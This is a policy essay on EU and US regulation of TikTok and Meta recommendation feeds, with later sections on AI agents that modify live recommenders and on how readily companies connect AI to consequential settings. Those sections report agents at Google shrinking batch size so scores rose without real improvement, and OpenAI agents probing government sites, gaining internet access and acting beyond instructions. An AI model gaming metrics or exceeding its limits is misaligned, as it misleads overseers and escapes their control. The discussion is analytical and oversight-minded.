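TikTok's 2025 assessment shows how hard it is to judge whether a company has done enough. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the assessment deals with "Concentrated Content", videos that TikTok's rules allow but that could harm someone who sees many in a row. TikTok includes this problem in a broader category of risks, which it rates as medium-high before safeguards and medium afterwards. Its main safeguard is "dispersion", software that tries to avoid recommending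 a series of similar videos.

The report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok accepts. To support the lower rating, it cites removals of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that those figures can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok leaves up. If the app showed a teenager forty permitted videos about dieting, the number of removals would be the same whether the videos appeared in a row or were spread among others.

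The Commission reached two preliminary findings against TikTok on these grounds in 2026. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes the first, and its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the second. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) give more detail on the second.

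| | 6 February: addictive design | 6 November: "rabbit holes" |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission objects to | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Repeated videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image |
| Why it considers TikTok's safeguards inadequate | Users can easily dismiss the time-management tools, and parental controls take time and skill to set up | Dispersion leaves too much repetition, and tapping "not interested" may not change the feed enough |
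| What it wants TikTok to change | Disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender | Stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on stated preferences, improve user controls and test the algorithm regularly |

TikTok rejects both findings, calling the first "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the second "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026).

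The Chinese video app's sleep reminders increased night-time use. A night-time break that stops the feed might work better than a reminder within it, but TikTok would need to test it.

The November finding concerns the ranking more directly. Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, the man's two viewings of the canal clip would no longer lead the app to show him more like it. The app would have to rely on other evidence, such as searches, follows and survey answers.

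That evidence is much scarcer, so the feed might become less useful, especially to people who watch without ever tapping anything. Edward Taelman, a lawyer quoted in Crowell & Moring's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*, raised a related objection to the February finding, saying that the Commission was in effect telling TikTok to design a less "attractive" app. Meta's experience suggests that the loss may be smaller than it seems. Satisfaction and engagement both rose when Meta used survey answers to improve its Reels recommendations. But Meta added the surveys to its behavioural data and didn't have to stop using viewing time.

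The evidence of harm is also open to dispute, since experiments that change only the feed have found little lasting effect on well-being. But those experiments mostly involved adults, and the Commission is particularly worried about minors and vulnerable people. The Commission also uses "rabbit hole" to mean repetitive recommendations, while much of the research on YouTube uses it to mean increasingly extreme ones. Evidence that recommendations rarely become more extreme therefore doesn't address the Commission's concern.

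The investigators studied roughly 20,000 videos and consulted psychiatrists, psychologists and system design specialists, according to Martin. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules to show that harm could come from the sequence of videos. They keep their testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them, so outside researchers can't yet check the results.

The Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok made particular people ill, because Articles 34 and 35 concern how well a company assesses and reduces risks. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the Act neither defines nor explicitly prohibits addictive design. This makes it easier to apply the Act to new designs, but harder for a company to know in advance how many dieting videos are too many.

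TikTok's own experiments might provide better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had excluded a control group of about 10% of users from changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing this group with other users could show whether the changes reduced harm, though his death alone can't show whether they would have helped him. The comparison requires withholding an existing safeguard from some users. US senators demanded answers from TikTok in August 2026.

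Neither finding is a final decision. According to EUbusiness, TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the board of national regulators before it can issue a decision and a fine. ByteDance reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. On 30 November, the Commission's monthly round-up still listed the rabbit-hole finding as preliminary.

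The investigation began in February 2024 and has produced five preliminary findings, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). The German group argues that the Commission can impose temporary measures before a final decision, because the Act allows them where users face serious harm. The Commission has also been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024. It has not issued a preliminary finding on them, though in July 2026 it accused Meta of addictive design on Facebook and Instagram.

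The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. A regulator applying this ban to a feed would have to show that the feed's ranking is a manipulative or deceptive technique, and researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation.

### Protecting minors

A third preliminary finding against TikTok in 2026 concerns minors' accounts. The app lets minors make their accounts public and can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user through the For You feed, according to *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

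The Commission wants stricter rules for children than the Digital Services Act contains. Its proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, would ban social media accounts for children under 13 and allow those aged 13 and 14 only limited accounts, accessed through a parent's account. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that the limited accounts would be capped at one hour a day. The proposal needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

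Reports differ on how far the proposal would restrict ranking for minors. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, describes a ban on "profiling-based recommender feeds", while Martin describes a ban on relying solely on engagement signals. A feed that combined viewing time with a few survey answers might be allowed under the rule Martin describes but not under the one LaCasse describes.

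Under the KIDS Act, platforms would have to show that their services are safe, and the Commission would have to finish investigations within 90 days. That would be a large change from the TikTok case, in which officials spent two and a half years developing methods to investigate a company that already had most of the data.

To enforce age limits, companies have to check the ages of adults as well as children. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European Consumer Organisation, says that age verification would raise serious privacy concerns and isn't a "silver bullet". CCIA Europe, which lobbies for technology companies, warns that the data collected would attract criminals. Australia already bans younger teenagers from having social media accounts, but its online safety regulator has found that many get around the ban fairly easily.

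California and New York restrict minors' feeds instead of their accounts. California's 2024 law prohibits platforms from algorithmically recommending posts to under-18s without a parent's consent. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. The state's attorney general enforces the law. Companies currently have to act only when they know a user's age, but from January 2027 they will have to take reasonable steps to identify minors.

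New York passed a similar law the same year. It also bars companies from sending minors notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. The law takes effect 180 days after the state attorney general's office issues final rules, and she can then seek up to $5,000 per violation. She proposed draft rules in September 2025.

The companies mainly object that ranking posts is speech, which the First Amendment to the US constitution protects from government interference. The Supreme Court gave this argument considerable support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it compared a platform's choice of posts to an editor's choice of articles. But the court did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand, partly because whether a personalised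 feed expresses anything depends on how it works.

This makes the details of ranking legally important. The more a company relies on predicted engagement, as X does, the less its ranking resembles an editor's judgement. But people at X still choose the weights and filters, and a court could treat those decisions as editorial.

In August 2026, Meta, Google and TikTok asked a federal judge to immediately block enforcement of California's law, a week after he had ruled against them, according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Meta argued that the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", which is partly convincing. Reels depends on predictions to choose from a vast number of public videos, but Instagram used a chronological feed until 2016, so a feed without predictions would be familiar to people who used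 it then.

### Paying for harm

Section 230, a 1996 American law, gives companies strong protection against lawsuits over what their users post. People who say social media harmed them therefore tend to sue over the design of the apps instead of particular posts.

iDrop News' *The Cost of a Like* reported that juries in California and New Mexico found against social media companies in March 2026. In California, an individual had sued Meta and Google, and the judge had not yet entered a final judgment when the article was published. In New Mexico, the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators. The state had based its case on fake profiles that investigators used to record sexual solicitations and Meta's response. The New Mexico verdict is therefore better evidence about failures to protect children from other users than about how engagement ranking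 affects children.

A larger case began in August, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland. Meta settled with them and most other states on 26 August, in the second week of the trial (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). The settlement includes 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026).

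The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) values Meta's settlement with states at up to $17.1 billion. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* puts the guaranteed minimum at $12.1 billion. That is about 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, roughly the most the EU could fine it for a breach. Meta pays most of the rest only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make payments of their own.

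Meta also agreed to limit under-18s to two hours a day by default, and only a parent can raise the limit, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. The agreement requires Meta to block the apps at night and mute notifications during school hours, among other terms (Meta, 2026). An independent auditor will check how well the measures work, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. The agreement needed the court's approval.

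These limits reduce the time teenagers spend on the feed, but they don't stop Meta from ranking posts by predicted engagement during those two hours. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that the deal leaves Meta's business of selling attention to advertisers intact. European officials similarly told journalists that their TikTok case addresses the recommender more deeply than TikTok's separate settlement in Alabama.

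Because Meta settled, the jury never decided whether the states were right. But the lawsuit had already given the states evidence that outsiders rarely see. EPIC reports that their claims relied heavily on internal research and messages that Meta had to hand over before the trial. European researchers, meanwhile, were still waiting in September for their first request for internal data to be approved. Further lawsuits could bring out more evidence, since the settlement doesn't cover claims by individuals or school districts.

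States have begun to use the same approach against chatbots. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Section 230 may protect OpenAI less than it protects social media companies, because ChatGPT writes its own answers instead of passing on other people's posts.

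### Who controls TikTok's American algorithm

The US government has intervened most directly in TikTok's case. A 2024 law banned the app unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent company, gave up control of the American business. Congress was worried that China's government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. TikTok argued that the law violated the right to free speech, but the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, relying on the risk to users' data.

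A new joint venture took over in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15%, while ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture retrains, tests and updates the recommender using American users' data. Oracle stores the recommender in its data centres and checks that the venture follows its security rules. ByteDance's companies still run advertising and online shopping on the American app.

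Oracle therefore inspects a system it also profits from. Its role is to protect the data and prevent foreign interference, which doesn't require it to check whether the feed keeps teenagers awake. The 2024 law also doesn't limit what the new owners can train the recommender to maximise, so they could remove all Chinese influence and still rank videos by how long people watch.

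## How readily AI systems are given access to consequential settings

Most of the laws and lawsuits over feeds came after billions of people had started using them. That order of events supports a broader argument about AI, which has four premises:

1. Companies deployed systems that act on many people when it paid to do so.
2. They gave these systems more reach as the systems became more capable.
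3. Outside checks came later.
4. The same incentives apply to more capable systems.

If all four are true, nobody should assume that companies will keep capable AI apart from the world by default. Many earlier discussions of advanced AI assumed that developers would study a new system on an isolated computer before connecting it to anything. A company might still do that with a particular system, but one would need a specific reason to expect it.

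The history of feeds fits the first three premises fairly well. YouTube made watch time its target while it was trying to build an advertising business. Prediction once added a few items to what people found through search and subscriptions, and it now chooses most of what they see. The European Commission issued its preliminary findings against TikTok's recommender in 2026, about fourteen years after YouTube adopted watch time. But this history can't establish the fourth premise, because companies might treat more capable systems more carefully. How companies use capable AI now is better evidence, and several of them let it modify their recommenders.

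### AI agents that modify live recommenders

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor or a database, to carry out a task in many steps. Companies have begun to use agents for the work that engineers do in the outer loop, such as thinking of changes to a feed, writing the code and testing it. *RecHarness* (2026) describes one such system and lists five others, all from 2026.

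Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe an agent that adjusts live recommenders at Meta. One of these is a video service that collects candidates from several sources, much as X collects posts from Thunder and Phoenix. Engineers typically set each source's share of the candidates by hand and seldom revise it. CORAL revises the shares every three days:

1. Tools summarise how many videos each source supplied and how many of them people went on to watch.
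2. The agent looks up its settings from the last three cycles and their measured effects, and estimates what its latest change did.
3. It proposes new shares, and a conventional program makes sure they stay within a fixed budget.
4. The new shares go live, an A/B test measures the result, and the result goes into the agent's memory.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 candidates per request. The agent asks for 500 from followed accounts, 450 from videos similar to those the user has watched, and 140 from videos popular nearby. That makes 1,090, so the program substitutes a close allocation that fits, such as one with 30 fewer from each source. The agent can't exceed the budget, however poor its reasoning. But the budget limits only the computing used to run the feed, not how the agent follows its instructions to improve engagement.

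CORAL's first attempt raised watch time slightly, and its second overcorrected and had no measurable effect. After several more cycles, it reached an allocation that raised watch time by 0.15% and viewing sessions by 0.16% in a test on millions of users. On another Meta service, the agent allocated computing power among different groups of users, which saved millions of dollars a year without a measurable loss of engagement. The language model cost only tens of dollars per deployment.

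CORAL applies its changes directly while a person supervises, and Azhar and colleagues expect automated limits to replace more of that supervision as confidence in the agent grows. Judged by the four questions, the agent has its own connection to the world, because its changes take effect without individual approval and their results affect what it does next. However, its memory covers only about nine days. If a new allocation gradually put people off the app over two months, the agent would no longer have a record of the decision when the loss appeared.

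YouTube lets its agents change more. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that share a journal of past experiments. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes to a ranking model, train new versions or score them on past data. Once a day, the online agent ranks the candidates, puts the best into live tests and ends tests that look unpromising. Engineers only have to supply the initial idea and review the final results, so people in a test may be using a version of the feed that no engineer has approved.

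The agents can also rewrite the reward, which determines what the ranking model learns to pursue. In one case, an agent analysed viewing records and added a signal of whether someone was actively engaging with the site. The main measure for that part of YouTube rose by 0.17%, and the measure for YouTube as a whole rose by 0.05%. Engineers still choose these overall measures, but a language model at YouTube now makes some of the decisions that people made in the X and Kuaishou systems described earlier, such as how many points a reply or a long view should earn.

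Wang and colleagues compared the agents' improvements with changes that engineers had launched in the traditional way on the same part of YouTube over the previous six months. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of those launches on the YouTube-wide measure and 73% on the local one. The comparison covers only changes good enough to launch, so it doesn't show how often the agents failed. The agents can fail often and still find improvements, because they run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with between one and ten for engineers. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months.

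Kuaishou's engineers report a similar pattern in *AgentX* (2026). Over three weeks, three copies of the AgentX system produced 374 ideas for the company's main feed and its local-services business. Reviewers and automatic checks passed 106 of these, AgentX turned 100 into live tests, and ten did well enough for full rollout. A larger share of engineers' ideas reach rollout, 5.1% compared with 2.7% of AgentX's. But each copy of AgentX ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, and produced 3.7 times as much extra app time per week as an engineer did. Together the rollouts raised time in the app by 0.561% and brought in more than 100 million yuan a year from local services.

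One of AgentX's experiments shows how it uses the results of a live test. To increase watch time, it first boosted videos that people tended to share, save or replay. The gain was weak, and AgentX's analysis attributed this to low-quality viral clips that also prompt such behaviour. The second version boosted a video only for the part of its score above a threshold:

ranking score = base score × (1 + weight × amount above the threshold)

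If the threshold were 0.3, a clip scoring 0.2 would get no boost, and one scoring 0.7 would get a boost based on the 0.4 above the threshold. The weight also varied with how active the user was. This version raised watch time by 0.071%.

A person decides which ideas AgentX may build. After a live test, the system automatically blocks changes that severely damage the metrics Kuaishou protects, such as user retention. If the damage is moderate, a person reviews the change and can approve it if the gain is large enough.

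The Chinese games company NetEase stops its agents earlier. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system for DASHEN, its app for gaming communities. Several agents propose changes and criticise each other's proposals. The system then writes the code, trains a model and tests it on past data. It did this 1,586 times over several months. Engineers choose which candidates enter a live test, and a launch review must approve each full rollout. The paper reports nine launch reviews with positive results. In eight of them, time spent on content rose by 1% to 1.7%, but the paper doesn't give confidence intervals.

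| System | What the agents do on their own | Where a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL (Meta) | Change a live recommender's settings every three days | At no step in the cycle, though a person supervises |
| YouTube's two agents | Write and train new models, and start and stop live tests | At the end, when engineers review the results of an idea they supplied |
| AgentX (Kuaishou) | Write code, run live tests and judge the results | Before coding, and after a test that does moderate damage to protected measures |
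| AutoLR (NetEase) | Write code, train models and test them on past data | Before a live test, and again before full rollout |

Other teams keep tighter control. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that improved a large search-ranking system and raised search volume by 0.23%, while people controlled the objectives, the final review of the model and the live experiment. The agents in *AURA* (2026) can read production data but not change it. They edit only an isolated copy of the code, and a named engineer must approve each finding before anyone acts on it. Companies choose which systems to describe in public, so these examples can't show how common each arrangement is.

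### How agents can produce false progress

The people who approve changes rely on the agents' test results, which can be misleading. When a test on past data shows a large enough improvement, AutoLR keeps the change and uses the new version as the baseline for later experiments. But scores can differ slightly by chance, even when the same model is trained twice. Because AutoLR tends to keep lucky changes and drop unlucky ones, its log can show steady progress that isn't real. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet".

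Suppose AutoLR tests 100 changes that make no difference, comparing each with a fresh run of the current version, and one in twenty passes the 0.001 improvement threshold by chance. The system keeps about five of them. The improvements in its log then add up to at least 0.005, although the model is no better. The model could even be worse, because a slightly harmful change can also pass by chance, and every later version would inherit it.

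AutoLR may have kept some changes that did well only by luck. When Zhang and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.001 to past results, 4.7% of changes to one feed and 8.5% of changes to the other passed it. The middle half of all results covered a range of about 0.0012, so the threshold was no larger than the ordinary spread between experiments. That spread reflects both luck and real differences between changes, so it doesn't show how many of the kept changes were lucky. AutoLR had an option to raise its threshold when results were noisy, but the option was switched off, and one good run was enough for a change to be kept.

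Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a run before changing the baseline. They think the immediate danger is wasted effort rather than a worse feed, because engineers still control the live tests. CORAL does not repeat runs before changing its baseline, although its A/B tests on millions of users make a lucky result less likely.

More data doesn't help if an agent finds a way to raise the score without improving the feed. In *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026), agents at Google completed 41 experiments in about two days on a model that, like X's Phoenix, finds candidates by comparing embeddings. The winning version raised Google's measure of user satisfaction by 3.77% in a live test.

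In a separate session, however, the agents cut the batch size, the number of examples the model trains on at once, from about 8,000 to 1,000. The model has to pick the right video for each user from those in the batch, so the chance of a random guess being right rose from about one in 8,000 to one in 1,000. The scores went up although the model had not improved. A person noticed, and the team went back to the earlier version. Someone checking 100 experiments a week instead of ten has less time to notice such problems.

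### Cases that don't fit the premises

Recommendation algorithms are a biased sample for judging how readily companies give AI systems access to consequential settings. A search for AI systems that act on billions of people will find only those that companies chose to deploy, and will miss those they held back. A fair test would start with a list of profitable systems drawn up before any were deployed, and count how many companies deployed theirs without waiting for outside evidence.

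AI that helps radiologists look for breast cancer is some evidence against the premise that AI systems are readily given access to consequential settings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the cancer news site ecancer. Health services therefore had a financial reason to adopt the software, but the researchers went on to check what happened to the patients.

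Meta and Kuaishou also randomise people in their feeds' A/B tests, and in far larger numbers than this trial did. The trial differs in that its researchers counted cancers, rather than the views and visits that A/B tests mostly measure, and published the results for outsiders to judge. Radiologists also continued to read the scans, so the software's findings didn't affect patients without a person's approval.

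Contrary to the second premise, OpenAI has restricted some models because they had become more capable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first steps, taken after an incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also required the strictest isolation for Astra, a forthcoming model that might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing it covers.

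In late September OpenAI again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, until 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access on 20 September. The company was willing to give up speed for isolation. According to its later post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

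Both pauses, though, removed the models' access only after incidents had occurred. The September pause also affected only internal development, while ChatGPT and OpenAI's public programming interface kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Astra's isolation was also temporary. By October, an engineer outside the company had used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings'* (2026).

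The third premise also has exceptions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached a critical level of capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the model evaluation group METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share. So AI companies made some of their rules before the incidents. But these are internal checks, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the group that oversees the framework.

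Some outside checks were also in place before agents that modify feeds, because the largest platforms in the EU already had to assess their risks every year. But CORAL can complete about 120 cycles between annual assessments, so a review couldn't cover every change and would have to examine how the agent works and what limits it has.

### What separates slow from fast connection

Mammography software probably went through a trial partly because, in most countries, a company needs a regulator's permission to sell software for diagnosing patients and has to produce evidence first. A company can launch a new feed without permission, and outsiders who suspect harm have to find the evidence afterwards. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would shift some of that burden to platforms. A regulator could hardly license every version of a feed that changes every three days, but it could approve limits on how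 an agent may change it, much as CORAL's fixed budget already limits cost.

Harm is also easier to see in medicine than in recommendation algorithms. Doctors can trace a missed cancer to one patient and one scan, but nobody can identify which users a 0.1% change in ranking harmed. American lawmakers responded quickly once AI systems had caused visible security incidents in the summer of 2026. They stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

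Liability can slow a company down only if the company expects to pay. Hospitals and medical device makers know that injured patients may sue. Meta agreed to its large settlement with American states in 2026, long after it had built its feeds, so the prospect of paying probably did little to slow their initial deployment.

Competition gives companies a reason to grant AI systems access quickly. If one video app's agents run 100 experiments a week, a rival that runs ten will probably miss some improvements. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for slower development. However, a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Countries face the same problem. President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because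 it was leading China and meant to stay ahead.

Mammography systems differ from recommendation feeds in licensing, visibility of harm and liability, so comparing the two can't show which factor matters most. A third case, automated trading, helps separate these factors. Trading losses are visible within minutes and often fall on the firm responsible, yet firms still connected their programs to markets, and exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual shares only after the flash crash. Visible harm and liability may therefore do little to delay deployment when speed is profitable. Prior licensing is then the most likely reason mammography systems came into use more slowly, though three cases are too few to be confident.

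### From recommenders to general agents

Companies have good reasons to connect feeds more readily than general agents. A feed can only choose among items that already exist, and engineers can quickly restore an earlier ranking. A general agent can write messages, run code and spend money, and some of those actions can't be undone. Condon reports that OpenAI agents found freely available information from the SEC, the US markets regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions.

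This difference is smaller than it seems, because reversing a change to a feed doesn't reverse its effects on people. The Chinese video app's sleep reminders increased night-time use for weeks after they ended. Feeds may also go beyond existing items, since Meta expects its apps to generate content for each user.

The agents that modify recommenders also make the argument less dependent on analogy, because CORAL and AutoLR use general-purpose language models. Companies have therefore already given such models a role in running or developing consequential systems. Their access is narrow, since CORAL can choose only from settings that engineers have listed. But Meta granted this access for gains of a fraction of a percent, and better models would make wider access more profitable. In Wang and colleagues' test on YouTube's task, a smaller version of Google's Gemini model found much worse changes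 than the larger one.

Recommenders are therefore fairly strong evidence that companies will readily connect agents to consequential settings when the work is profitable, routine and done in small steps, no licence is needed, and harm is hard to see. The evidence is weaker for work that requires permission in advance and for the most capable unreleased models, whose failures have been serious enough for OpenAI to isolate them at considerable cost. The argument doesn't imply that companies will connect every system, or that connected systems will do harm. But anyone who expects a particular system to stay isolated should be able to name the law, licence or cost that will keep it that way.

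CORAL may provide a further test. Azhar and colleagues suggest extending it from dividing up resources to changing the retrieval and ranking logic, and they want to reduce human supervision. If Meta gave the agent control of ranking but required a person to approve each change, that would count against the argument, because the company would be adding checks as it gave the agent more control.
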